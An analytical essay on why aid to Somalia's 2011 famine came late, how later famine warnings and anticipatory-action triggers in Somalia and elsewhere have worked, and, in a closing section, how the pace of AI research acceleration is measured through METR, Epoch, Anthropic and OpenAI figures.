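Agencies treat acute malnutrition in 15 percent of children as an emergency, but this threshold was of little use as a warning in southern Somalia. UN figures quoted by Save the Children and Oxfam put the median rate there at 16 percent in August 2010, after exceptionally good rains. Because the rate exceeded the threshold even in a good season, the warning was easy to ignore. But the rate then rose to 25 percent in January 2011, and anyone who compared the two figures could have seen that this year was different.

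Habituation also explains the funding poorly. Donors gave less to the Somalia appeal in the first half of 2011 than in the same months of any of the previous three years. If they had thought 2011 was just another bad year, they should have given about the usual amount. Bradbury's idea allows for some decline, since donors may slowly come to accept a permanent emergency and give less towards it. But it is a less convincing explanation for funding halving in three years, and US policy is a more direct cause.

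### Waiting for the next rains

In early 2011 nobody knew whether the March–May rains would fail. Agencies that had just finished negotiating their appeal for the year chose to keep it and hope for decent rain. Bailey reports that aid staff in Kenya also said hope for decent rain was one of their main reasons for not mobilising earlier.

It was uncertain whether a large famine response would be needed, but that was a poor reason to delay food for people who were already hungry. According to Save the Children and Oxfam, some agencies made the crisis an organisation-wide priority as early as February, while Oxfam did so at the end of June and Save the Children in early July. All of them had access to the same forecasts, so those that waited because of the uncertainty could have acted sooner.

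Waiting was also riskier than it looked, because a response takes time to start. Bailey cites research which found that agencies working with herders in the Horn of Africa typically needed three to five months to start a response. An agency that decided in mid-March to respond would have started between mid-June and mid-August. If it waited until the end of May, when the rains had plainly failed, it would have started between the end of August and the end of October. Agencies that wait too long can end up delivering fodder when the pasture has recovered, or seeds after the rain has passed. The same research found that advance preparation, most of which needed no extra funding, could cut the lead time to between a few days and a few weeks.

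### The same drought in Kenya and Ethiopia

The response was also late in neighbouring Kenya, so al-Shabaab and the laws against it do not fully explain the delay in Somalia. *IASC Real-Time Evaluation of the Humanitarian Response to the Horn of Africa* (Duncalf, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2012) found that agencies and the government in Kenya took no decisive action until after the March–May rains had failed, despite good early warning. By mid-April the UN's central emergency fund had paid out about $6 million for a crisis that eventually affected 3.75 million Kenyans. Agencies did not formally apply to the fund's rapid-response facility until 14 July.

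The evaluators concluded that media coverage finally drove the decision to act. By then hunger was serious. In May, surveys in eastern Turkana, in northern Kenya, found that 37 percent of children were acutely malnourished, above the famine threshold for malnutrition.

For 2011 the UN first requested $526 million for Kenya and about $530 million for Somalia. In the first half of the year, donors provided less than half of the money for Kenya. By 20 July they had provided about 58 percent of the first request for Somalia, by Bailey's figures. That percentage overstates how well Somalia's needs were funded, because agencies had limited the appeal to what they thought they could deliver. Even so, donors left a large part of the Kenyan appeal unfunded, although no comparable legal restrictions applied there.

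In Ethiopia the warnings did prompt some early action. The government's safety-net programme, which gave regular food and cash to millions of poor people, set aside 20 percent of its budget for emergencies. The government used this reserve in 2011, but a larger backup reserve came into use only in September. Politics caused delay in Ethiopia too, because the government and its partners negotiated over how many people needed aid. The official figure was 2.8 million in February, among the lowest in years, and 4.5 million by July. Donors suspected that even the July figure was too low.

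Late aid did far less harm in Kenya and Ethiopia than in Somalia. The IASC concluded that help reached most people there in time but failed to prevent a famine in Somalia. An evaluation quoted by Save the Children and Oxfam found no catastrophic death rates in Kenya or Ethiopia except among refugees, although there was much more malnutrition than there would have been with earlier action.

The comparison therefore supports officials' incentives and the hope of rain as explanations, because these apply in both Kenya and Somalia. It cannot separate their effects from each other or from those of habituation, since northern Kenya also has frequent droughts. Aid was also late in Kenya's 2005–6 drought, when al-Shabaab's bans were not an obstacle. Ethiopia's reserve fits Bailey's account, because officials could spend it without persuading a foreign donor to take a new risk. But Ethiopia also had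 a stronger government than Somalia and better relations with the West, and three countries are too few to isolate one cause.

Politics and access may still have caused extra delay in Somalia, and the comparison with Kenya makes them more plausible as reasons why the delay was so deadly. Kenya is also not a fully independent comparison. On 28 July, eight days after the famine declaration in Somalia, the UN raised its request for Kenya to $741 million as part of a regional appeal, and donations rose afterwards. News of the famine probably helped raise money for Kenya's response, which might otherwise have come even later.

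### Five conditions for a timely response

Seal and Bailey propose five conditions that aid agencies need to respond in time. The table summarizes their definitions and the situation in southern and central Somalia.

| Condition | What it means | Situation before the declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Presence | The agency or a partner is physically in the area | WFP had left in January 2010 |
| Access | It can reach people in need, usually because all the main fighting parties accept it | Al-Shabaab had banned WFP but tolerated some other organisations |
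| Operational capacity | It can provide aid on the scale that people need | Most agencies managed projects remotely from Nairobi |
| Adequate funding | It gets enough money in good time | Funding had fallen by half since 2008 |
| Legal protection | It can work on humanitarian principles without fear of prosecution | Agencies feared prosecution under US law |

The five conditions depend on one another. Fear of prosecution discouraged agencies from asking for money, and agencies' links to Western donors made it harder for them to get access. An agency that met four of the conditions could still be unable to deliver anything.

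Seal and Bailey proposed the list but did not test it on other crises, and the response in Kenya suggests that it is incomplete. Agencies there had a presence, a government that wanted their help and no comparable legal threat in most of the drought area, but they still started late. The list covers whether agencies can respond but not whether anyone decides to. Its funding condition is also nearly circular, since the lack of early money was a large part of the failure it is meant to explain.

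Seal and Bailey blame mainly politics. Bailey's own report does too, but their agreement adds little evidence because he worked on both. The IASC divides the blame more widely, among al-Shabaab, Western counter-terrorism policy and the UN-led team of agencies responsible for Somalia. It says the team misread the crisis and acted with too little urgency.

### Would an earlier declaration have been enough?

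The argument for an earlier declaration is that much changed after 20 July even though al-Shabaab remained in control. Donors gave more in a month than in the previous seven, and the United States eased its rules. The declaration also settled a long argument between agencies over whether to hand out cash or food. Some had a financial reason to prefer food, since WFP's country offices earned a margin on the value of the food they delivered. Agencies then went ahead with cash, which evaluations found effective and which did not depend on WFP convoys. If a declaration in early June had brought about these changes, help would have reached people about six weeks sooner, at a time when more than 20,000 were dying each month. Parts of the south had already crossed the other two famine thresholds, but a June declaration would also have required spring surveys of deaths.

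However, two other governments in the region declared emergencies before July, and neither declaration brought a rapid large-scale response. The president of Puntland, in northern Somalia, declared a drought emergency in November 2010 and asked for international help. His government released its own emergency funds, and businesses and Somalis abroad also contributed. But the crisis further south largely overshadowed Puntland's, even though malnutrition in parts of Puntland was well above emergency levels. Kenya declared a national disaster on 30 May 2011, but its government did not have mechanisms to coordinate the agencies' work until August. These are imperfect comparisons because neither declaration used the word "famine". But the July famine declaration also came with shocking death rates and photographs of dying children, and an earlier one would have come with lower death rates and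 fewer such photographs.

An earlier declaration would not have lifted the ban on WFP or made the rains that helped end the famine come sooner. *Five levels of famine prevention* argues that averting a famine takes both technical assessment and political work to obtain money and access.

An earlier declaration would probably have saved many lives, because US rules and a lack of money were two of the main obstacles, and both eased within weeks of the actual declaration. But it would probably not have prevented the famine on its own. By June the second harvest was already failing, and even well-funded agencies needed al-Shabaab's permission to work in the areas it controlled.

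## What declarations and pre-agreed triggers have achieved: Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza

Donations to Somalia jumped after the famine declaration of July 2011, but one case cannot show how much the declaration contributed. Analysts have since classified famines in South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza. Somalia has also come close to famine again without reaching it, so we can check whether aid can grow without a declaration.

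### South Sudan, Sudan and Gaza

South Sudan offers the best evidence that declarations work. On 20 February 2017 its government and UN agencies declared famine in part of Unity State, after years of civil war, economic collapse and drought. About 100,000 people lived in the two affected counties. Santana credits the relief effort that followed with ending the famine by June.

Over the same months, hunger got worse in the rest of the country. The IPC counted 4.9 million people in Phase 3 or worse in February and 6 million in June. Hunger in South Sudan normally rises before the harvest, but in February analysts had expected only 5.5 million at the July peak. The declaration may have brought aid to the counties it named but done little for people elsewhere.

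In Sudan, the Famine Review Committee concluded on 1 August 2024 that famine was plausible in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in North Darfur, and would probably last into October. The two sides in the civil war were causing much of the hunger. The Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, looted towns and destroyed crops, while the army blocked food shipments into territory the group held. The classification gave neither side a military reason to stop. By December 2024 the IPC had found famine in at least five areas of Sudan, and in November 2025 it added the cities of El Fasher and Kadugli.

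The IPC classified famine in Gaza on 22 August 2025. An IPC alert on 29 July had reported that the thresholds for food and malnutrition had been crossed, but deaths were poorly measured. By then aid agencies had food waiting outside the territory but needed Israel's permission to bring it in. In December 2025 the IPC reported that no part of Gaza was still in Famine, after October's ceasefire had let in more aid and commercial food. The classification may have been one of many things that added to the pressure for the ceasefire.

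| Famine | Classified | First evidence, as Santana dates it | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unity State, South Sudan | 20 February 2017 | June 2015 | Over by June 2017, after a relief effort |
| Zamzam camp, Sudan | 1 August 2024 | February 2024 | Famine in more areas as the war went on |
| Gaza governorate | 22 August 2025 | March 2024 | Over by December 2025, after a ceasefire |

The dates of first evidence are rough. For Somalia, Santana gives March 2010 but counts about 132 days to the declaration in July 2011, which fits only if she meant March 2011. Her chronology has no funding figures, so it can't show whether donations jumped after the later classifications as they did in 2011. It does show that war and blocked access limited relief in Sudan and Gaza even after the hunger was widely known, so more money would have helped only as far as food could get through.

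Governments can also prevent a declaration. A former UN relief chief said that Ethiopia's government had blocked one for Tigray in 2021. The Famine Review Committee warned of a risk of Famine there, but thought that whether Tigray had formally crossed the threshold was "beside the point" because the suffering was already evident. Donor governments interfere too. According to Santana, the United States pushed for the retraction of a famine warning for northern Gaza in December 2024. An agency that waits for a declaration may therefore depend on a government that has a reason to prevent one.

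### Somalia in 2017 and 2022: more aid and no famine

Somalia came close to famine in 2017 and again in 2022, according to ARY News' *Parts of Somalia face famine risk for first time since 2022*. In January 2017 analysts warned of a risk of Famine, and donors and agencies expanded aid over the following months. The IPC did not classify a famine there that year.

The 2022 drought was the worst on record. WFP says its food and nutrition aid reached 8 million people and narrowly averted a catastrophe. WFP also tried a newer method that year, described in a separate WFP paper on early action. It sent $6.7 million in cash to more than 200,000 people through the Somali government's safety-net programme, to soften the drought's effects before they got worse. The payments averaged only about $33 a person, but they did not depend on food convoys.

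Donors did have a formal warning in September 2022, when the IPC projected that famine would occur in Baidoa and Burhakaba, two districts of Bay region, before the end of the year. But aid had started growing months earlier, and the IPC never found that a famine was under way. WFP has an interest in crediting its own work, but Checchi and Robinson's comparison of 2008 and 2011 also suggests that aid saved lives, since far more people died from high food prices when relief agencies were absent.

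Researchers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and Imperial College London estimated that the drought still caused about 43,000 excess deaths in Somalia in 2022, about half of them among children under five. That is roughly a sixth of the toll of 2010–12. In a country of more than 15 million people, these deaths, about 118 a day, added less than 0.1 to the daily death rate per 10,000 people, and the famine threshold is 2. A crisis can kill tens of thousands of people without reaching that threshold if the deaths are spread over a large enough area.

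Comparing 2022 with 2011 suggests that early aid saved lives, but nobody knows how many people would have died in 2022 without it. The death toll is a poor measure of whether the response succeeded. If 43,000 people died despite aid for 8 million, the aid may have prevented many more deaths, or come too late for many of them.

### Burhakaba, May to August 2026

The next serious warning concerned one of the same two districts. In January 2026 analysts had expected the April–June rains to be average or better, but the rains came late and were poor. A war in the Middle East raised the price of fuel and imported food, and traders in the south began to refuse Somali shillings. On 14 May the IPC's *Poor rains, rising prices, conflict and flood risk drive alarming levels* (2026) put 6 million Somalis in Phase 3 or worse, half a million more than the IPC's previous projection.

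In Burhakaba, 37.1 percent of children were acutely malnourished, well above the famine threshold of 30 percent. About 102,000 people, roughly half the district, were in Phase 3 or worse. The district had an average of three health and nutrition sites, down from 16 in 2023–24. But analysts counted nobody in Phase 5, so they reported a risk of Famine, meaning that famine could occur if the rains failed, food prices soared and less aid arrived than expected.

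By August the malnutrition rate in Burhakaba had fallen to 22.6 percent, according to FSNAU's *A new risk of Famine arises* (2026). That is still far above agencies' 15 percent emergency threshold, but it is a large improvement in four months.

FSNAU attributes most of the improvement to extra health and nutrition aid for the district and to better food supplies. In their joint statement, FAO's *Hunger and malnutrition crises persist in Somalia*, Somalia's government and the UN credit the rains as well as the aid. In May the IPC had expected harvests well below average even if the rains improved, but southern Somalia's cereal harvest was 32 percent above its long-term average, according to a report by FAO and WFP that Al-Shorouk covered in November. Two of the conditions for famine were the failure of the rains and a shortfall in aid, and Burhakaba seems to have avoided both.

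To measure the effect of the aid, researchers would need a similar district that had the same rain but no extra help. Without one, the evidence shows only that aid grew in Burhakaba around the time of the warning and that far fewer children were malnourished afterwards.

### Did the warning move money?

Agencies had already raised their plans before the May warning came out. In its May analysis, the IPC expected food aid to reach about 692,000 people a month from April to June, compared with 128,000 in the earlier projection. UN agencies said in a joint statement, which allAfrica carried in French, that aid to the worst areas, including Burhakaba, was already increasing. The May warning can't have caused an increase already included in its analysis, but earlier warnings may have.

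The planned fivefold increase is also misleading because the earlier plan assumed that most food aid would stop. The number of people who actually received food aid fell from 1.1 million in January to about 600,000 in June, according to OCHA figures in Xinhua's *Climate shocks, insecurity drive displacement in Somalia* (2026).

The UN requested $852 million for its 2026 response plan, according to Dawan Africa's *Somalia faces deepening humanitarian crisis amid drought and flood risks*. *UN agencies warn Somalia at risk of renewed famine* (Donmez, 2026) gives the share that donors had funded when the agencies issued the warning, and NRC's *Between Drought and Flood* (2026) gives a rounded share for July. The dollar amounts in the table are calculated from these shares.

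| Date in 2026 | Share of the plan funded | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 May | 15.2% | about $130 million |
| 23 July | about 20% | about $170 million |
| 17 November | 36% | about $307 million |

Donors gave about $29 million a month from January to mid-May and averaged about the same in the six months after the warning. The July figure suggests that they gave more slowly in the first ten weeks and faster after that. The monthly rates are approximate because donors often report payments late, but none is close to the $316 million that donors gave in the month after the 2011 famine declaration.

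On 14 June, a month after the warning, the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, released $10 million from the Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF). He said that "the window to prevent famine in Somalia is short" (Dhaysane, 2026, *UN releases $10M in emergency funding for Somalia amid hunger crisis*). The money was meant to help 640,000 people, which comes to less than $16 each.

Donors probably knew enough to give more. They had cut aid budgets around the world, and by August aid agencies in Somalia had only about a tenth of the resources available in 2022, as Shabelle Media Network's *WFP Warns Somalia Faces Deepening Humanitarian Crisis* (2026) reported from a briefing to the UN Security Council. The aid plan aimed to help only 2.4 million people, half of the 4.8 million expected to need aid. In November a UN spokesman said that at least 1.4 million of those people had not received the help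 they needed, according to TRT Haber's *BM*, a Turkish news report.

The warning therefore seems to have done little to increase total aid. It may have helped direct scarce aid to Burhakaba, much as the 2017 declaration may have done for two counties in South Sudan. If so, other hungry districts may have received less.

### Baidoa, September to November 2026

On 23 September the IPC reported a second risk of Famine, this time from flooding, among displaced people in the town of Baidoa. El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that tends to bring heavy rain to Somalia from October to December, was forecast to be exceptionally strong. Analysts expected nearly 26,000 of Baidoa's displaced people to be in Catastrophe by the end of the year. If floods and displacement were worse than expected, the camps could be in Famine.

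This assessment relied on data from April, so the agencies planned a new survey in October. On 25 November the IPC withdrew the warning. The severe floods had not happened, and UN News reported that they were unlikely before the end of the year. With new data on food, malnutrition, deaths and displacement, analysts no longer expected anyone to be in Catastrophe. But the IPC still classified the displaced people of Baidoa in Phase 4, Emergency.

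An official who remembers only the headlines would count this as a false alarm, though the IPC had never said that famine was the likely outcome. A warning about something with a one-in-five chance of happening should fail to come true four times out of five. But the IPC gave no probability, so nobody can judge from this one case whether the warning was too alarming. Judging that would require comparing many such warnings with what happened afterwards.

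Some donors paid before the floods were certain. In July, Fletcher (2026) announced in *East Africa* that the UN fund was ready to spend up to $100 million worldwide ahead of El Niño and had already allocated more than $20 million in six countries. In September, Britain gave Somalia £5 million for early warning, flood defences, temporary relocation and health services (Axadle, *UK announces £5 million to help Somali communities prepare for El Niño*). The European Commission announced €6 million for Somalia on 6 November (Europa Press, *Bruselas destina 13,5 millones de euros a África*), about a month after the rainy season began.

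Ordinary food aid was shrinking at the same time. FSNAU expected it to reach 411,500 people from July to September and fewer than 100,000 (less than 0.5 percent of the population) from October to December. If the floods had been severe, Baidoa would have been better prepared for flooding but would have had much less food.

### Plans that begin before anyone is certain

Donors who wait for certainty will usually be late, but paying for a full response to every warning wastes money. To reduce both risks, *Managing Famine Risk* (Bailey, 2013) recommends that agencies draw up a crisis calendar showing when each kind of help is useful and whether it could arrive in time. It also recommends that they revise their plans as the risk changes, check regularly that they are ready to start, and keep some spare capacity, such as food stored near places at risk.

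Many of these are low-regret steps, which cost little if the crisis never comes. For example, WFP used its advance food-purchasing fund to set up a supply line six months before the 2012 food crisis in the Sahel peaked.

Suppose a relief operation costs $20 million and takes four months to start. To deliver food by July, the agency must commit the whole amount in March, when it thinks the chance of a famine is 25 percent. If $1 million of preparation would cut the starting time to three weeks, the agency could spend that in March and decide about the rest in June, when it knows whether the rains have failed. If there is no crisis, it loses $1 million instead of $20 million. The early step is also easier for an official to approve, since nobody is likely to lose their job over preparations such as leasing a warehouse.

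In a phased plan, each stronger signal triggers a larger step. The table applies this idea to the Somali warnings of 2010–11. The plan is only an illustration and is not Bailey's.

| Signal | Step it could have started | What is lost if no famine comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16 December: most southern crops have failed | Find out who can still work in al-Shabaab areas; sign standby contracts with money-transfer companies | Some staff time |
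| 15 March: forecast of poor rains | Buy food and store it in the region; survey deaths in the south | Storage and survey costs |
| 6 May: poor April rains | Send cash to poor farming households | Little, since these families are already short of food |
| 7 June: the world's most severe food emergency | Start full relief and treatment for malnutrition | Probably little, for the same reason |

The survey of deaths is cheap, and the lack of one held up the classification in May and June 2011.

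Preparation can't make an armed group open a road, and it doesn't help a herder whose animals died in February if the agency postponed its decision until June. Agencies may also never carry out their plans. Bailey therefore wants donors to insist that agencies prove their help can arrive in time, and to agree among themselves how to share the cost of acting early. Bailey also wants donors to seek their parliaments' support beforehand, which would give officials some protection when a warning does not come true.

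### A real trigger: the UN's plan for drought in Somalia

Even with a good phased plan, someone still has to make a decision at each stage. A trigger settles part of that decision in advance. In what the UN calls anticipatory action, donors set money aside, agencies agree on what they would do with it, and the money is released when a forecast exceeds a fixed level.

OCHA designed its first such plan for Somalia in 2019. It used the share of the population that FSNAU and FEWS NET projected to be in each IPC phase:

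release money if Phase 3+ > 20% and (Phase 3+ is projected to rise by a further 5% or Phase 4+ > 2.5%)

"Phase 3+" means Phase 3 or worse. The trigger used hunger forecasts and required no malnutrition survey or death count, so it could be met long before a famine.

| Projection | Hunger forecast | Released |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Just short of the trigger | Nothing |
| July–September 2020 | 22% in Phase 3+ | $15 million |
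| April–June 2021 | 21.5% in Phase 3+ and 3.2% in Phase 4+ | $20 million |

The plan was for drought, but in 2020 Covid-19, locusts and floods pushed the projection over the threshold when no drought was coming. *UN OCHA Anticipatory Action*, a working paper on the pilot, found that the lack of a drought-specific trigger caused ambiguity. OCHA released the money, but it could have refused on the grounds that there was no drought, so the trigger reduced the room for argument without removing it.

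Whether the trigger fired wrongly in 2020 depends on its purpose. A family that loses its crop to locusts is as hungry as one that loses it to drought, and a trigger based on hunger can respond to causes that nobody foresaw. But it doesn't indicate which help to send, and agencies that have planned for a drought may have little ready for a flood. A rainfall trigger would match the planned help to the hazard, but it would have released nothing in 2020.

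The 2021 case was closer to what OCHA had intended. The rains of late 2020 had been poor, and forecasters expected another weak season. According to CERF, the $20 million was for 661,166 people, about $30 each, and came before an exceptionally severe drought.

### Would this trigger have worked in 2011 and 2026?

Applied to 2011, the trigger would probably have fired by 28 January, almost six months before the declaration. By then FSNAU counted 2.4 million people in need of aid, up from about 2 million the previous August and equal to about a third of the population. That rise meets the second condition whether "5%" means percentage points or a relative increase. The comparison is loose because FSNAU was using the older IPC scale and counting people already in need rather than forecasting.

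The result is less impressive than it looks. In August 2010, after exceptionally good rains, the affected share of the population was already more than a quarter, above the 20 percent threshold. With a threshold that low for Somalia, the trigger would have had to rely on its second condition to separate a bad year from an ordinary one. The $20 million would have been less than 4 percent of what the UN first requested for Somalia in 2011. It could have paid for preparation, more surveys and cash for some of the poorest families, but not for a famine response.

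The formula would not have separated one part of 2026 from another, because the projected share in Phase 3 or worse was above the threshold all year. It was 33 percent in February and March, 31 percent from April to June, 26 percent from July to September and 28 percent for the rest of the year. The Phase 4 condition was also met by a wide margin from April onwards. The trigger would have been useful earlier, because the share was about 17 or 18 percent in mid-2025 and must have crossed the threshold between then and early 2026. Once a country is above the threshold, officials need a second, higher trigger to show when conditions are getting worse.

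### How well the results have been measured

The working paper on the 2020 pilot drew on documents, observation of meetings and 24 interviews with staff of OCHA and other organisations. These are good sources on how the plan worked inside the UN, but they can't show how many families ate better because the money came early.

Agencies and donors spent $24 million before and during the early stages of Somalia's 2023 floods, repairing river banks, storing relief supplies and warning villages. It was the largest early-action effort ever linked to a seasonal forecast. The floods killed 188 people. A preprint described in Welsh Country's *Urgent Action Needed to Protect Somalia from Weather Event* compared this with 1997, the last year with a similar climate pattern, and found about 90 percent fewer deaths. Its lead author, David MacLeod of Cardiff University, called 2023 a "successful dress rehearsal",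 but the researchers could not confidently attribute the lower death toll to early action because the rain in 1997 was much more extreme.

Ethiopia had five below-average rainy seasons in a row from late 2020. Part of the case for early funding there is that CERF provided $20 million in December 2020, earlier than any other donor, according to ALNAP, a network that collects evaluations of humanitarian work. Some of the evidence on results comes from a satisfaction survey, in which recipients could say whether the help was useful but not how they would have fared without it. The money was for more than 900,000 people, about $22 each, and the drought eventually affected 17 million.

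## How AI acceleration is measured, and what has prompted action on it

OCHA could write a drought trigger for Somalia because analysts had already agreed how to count the people in each phase of hunger. AI progress has no comparable agreed scale, only several partial measures. The most informative of these come from the companies whose progress they measure.

Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models. The best-known independent measures come from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field.

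### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR pays specialists to do more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity and records how long they need. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the chance is one half.

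A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much faster. It does not mean that a model can do anything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, which is rarely true of office work. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

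The horizon has grown from about 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). To find the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 could solve some of METR's hardest. The next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored "at least" 16 hours. METR then added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

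The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizon measured for any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could therefore be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. He could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger specialists, in which case the doubling time could also be wrong.

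Each doubling of the time horizon may also not be an equal step in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

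METR released harder tests on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models on skills relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new tests included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. This limits automated research, because companies find it hard to train a model to choose a good research direction when nobody can quickly check the choice.

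### Epoch's index of test scores

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, into a single score, so that Epoch can compare models that were given different tests. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and its earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch gives as the trend since September 2024.

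Epoch found an earlier acceleration, with the best score growing about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. Judged by this index alone, progress in 2026 was fast but only slightly faster than in 2025.

The index may miss a recent change because it relies on models the public can use. Researchers at AI companies work with better models for months before those models are released. Scores can also rise because a company has trained its models to do well on tests. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI Builds Itself* argued that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI research, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

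### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at such evidence came out on 5 November. From 12 August to 29 October, four METR researchers worked at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

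They relied partly on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025 this index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic was making about two years' worth of its former progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models not yet on sale.

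The result depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried. With models from all developers included, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because earlier Claude models were better than their scores suggest, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

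METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the acceleration came from using AI in research. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR also cautioned that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

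Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the cuts leave readers having to trust METR, which can do such work only if companies give it access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

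One detail makes the finding more credible. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn.)

### How much of the research AI does

Other measures track AI research work rather than the resulting models. Anthropic's index estimates what share of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at under 1 percent in February and 26 percent in August. It acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings.

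A share of the work is also different from a gain in speed. If AI speeds up a fraction p of a project by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by:

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Even if Claude did its 26 percent instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, but the parts that stay slow soon limit the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when people could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

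OpenAI publishes more detail about its own research. OpenAI (2026) reports that by mid-August its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Fortune (2026) misread this as "more than three days of research output" per human day, but OpenAI had measured the agents' running time, not their output. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but that computing power had also increased, so the agents may not be the only cause.

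Success rates are more useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them.

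These figures support the sceptics' case. A success rate of 46 percent suggests that OpenAI's agents complete tasks of around two or three hours half the time, compared with at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tests. The models and tasks differ, but the gap is large. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is also widening. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's agents could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less, so his argument does not refute METR's finding for Anthropic's models.

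Staff surveys are the weakest evidence. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the figure they had reported for a previous model a few months earlier. The company's progress had only doubled, and METR gave the survey answers very little weight.

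METR has also tried a test that needs no company data. It compares what people and AI agents spend to achieve the same improvement in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spend about $2,500 for each 1 percent gain in speed, including the cost of failed ideas. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that two of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made real gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent with up to $10,000 per run. The agents were cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300 at best. The test is demanding because volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. The companies that made the two models have since released stronger ones.

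### Which measures move first

All of these measures could give early warning of a disaster caused by AI, but only some are leading indicators of faster AI progress, while others lag it. Measures of use change first, because researchers have to use AI before it can speed up their work. Test scores change later, once the resulting models exist.

| Measure and source | Recent value | Leading or lagging for acceleration | Main weakness |
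| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent workdays per human workday, OpenAI | 3.1 (August 2026) | Leading | Counts effort, not results |
| Share of research that Claude leads, Anthropic | 26% (August 2026) | Leading | Anthropic's own models rate the work |
| Success on research tasks of 2–4 hours, OpenAI | 46% (October 2026) | Leading | OpenAI estimates it from its own records |
| Time horizon, METR | At least 16 hours (spring 2026) | Lagging | Unreliable above 16 hours on the tasks used then |
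| Capabilities Index, Epoch | 167 (September 2026) | Lagging | Misses unreleased models |
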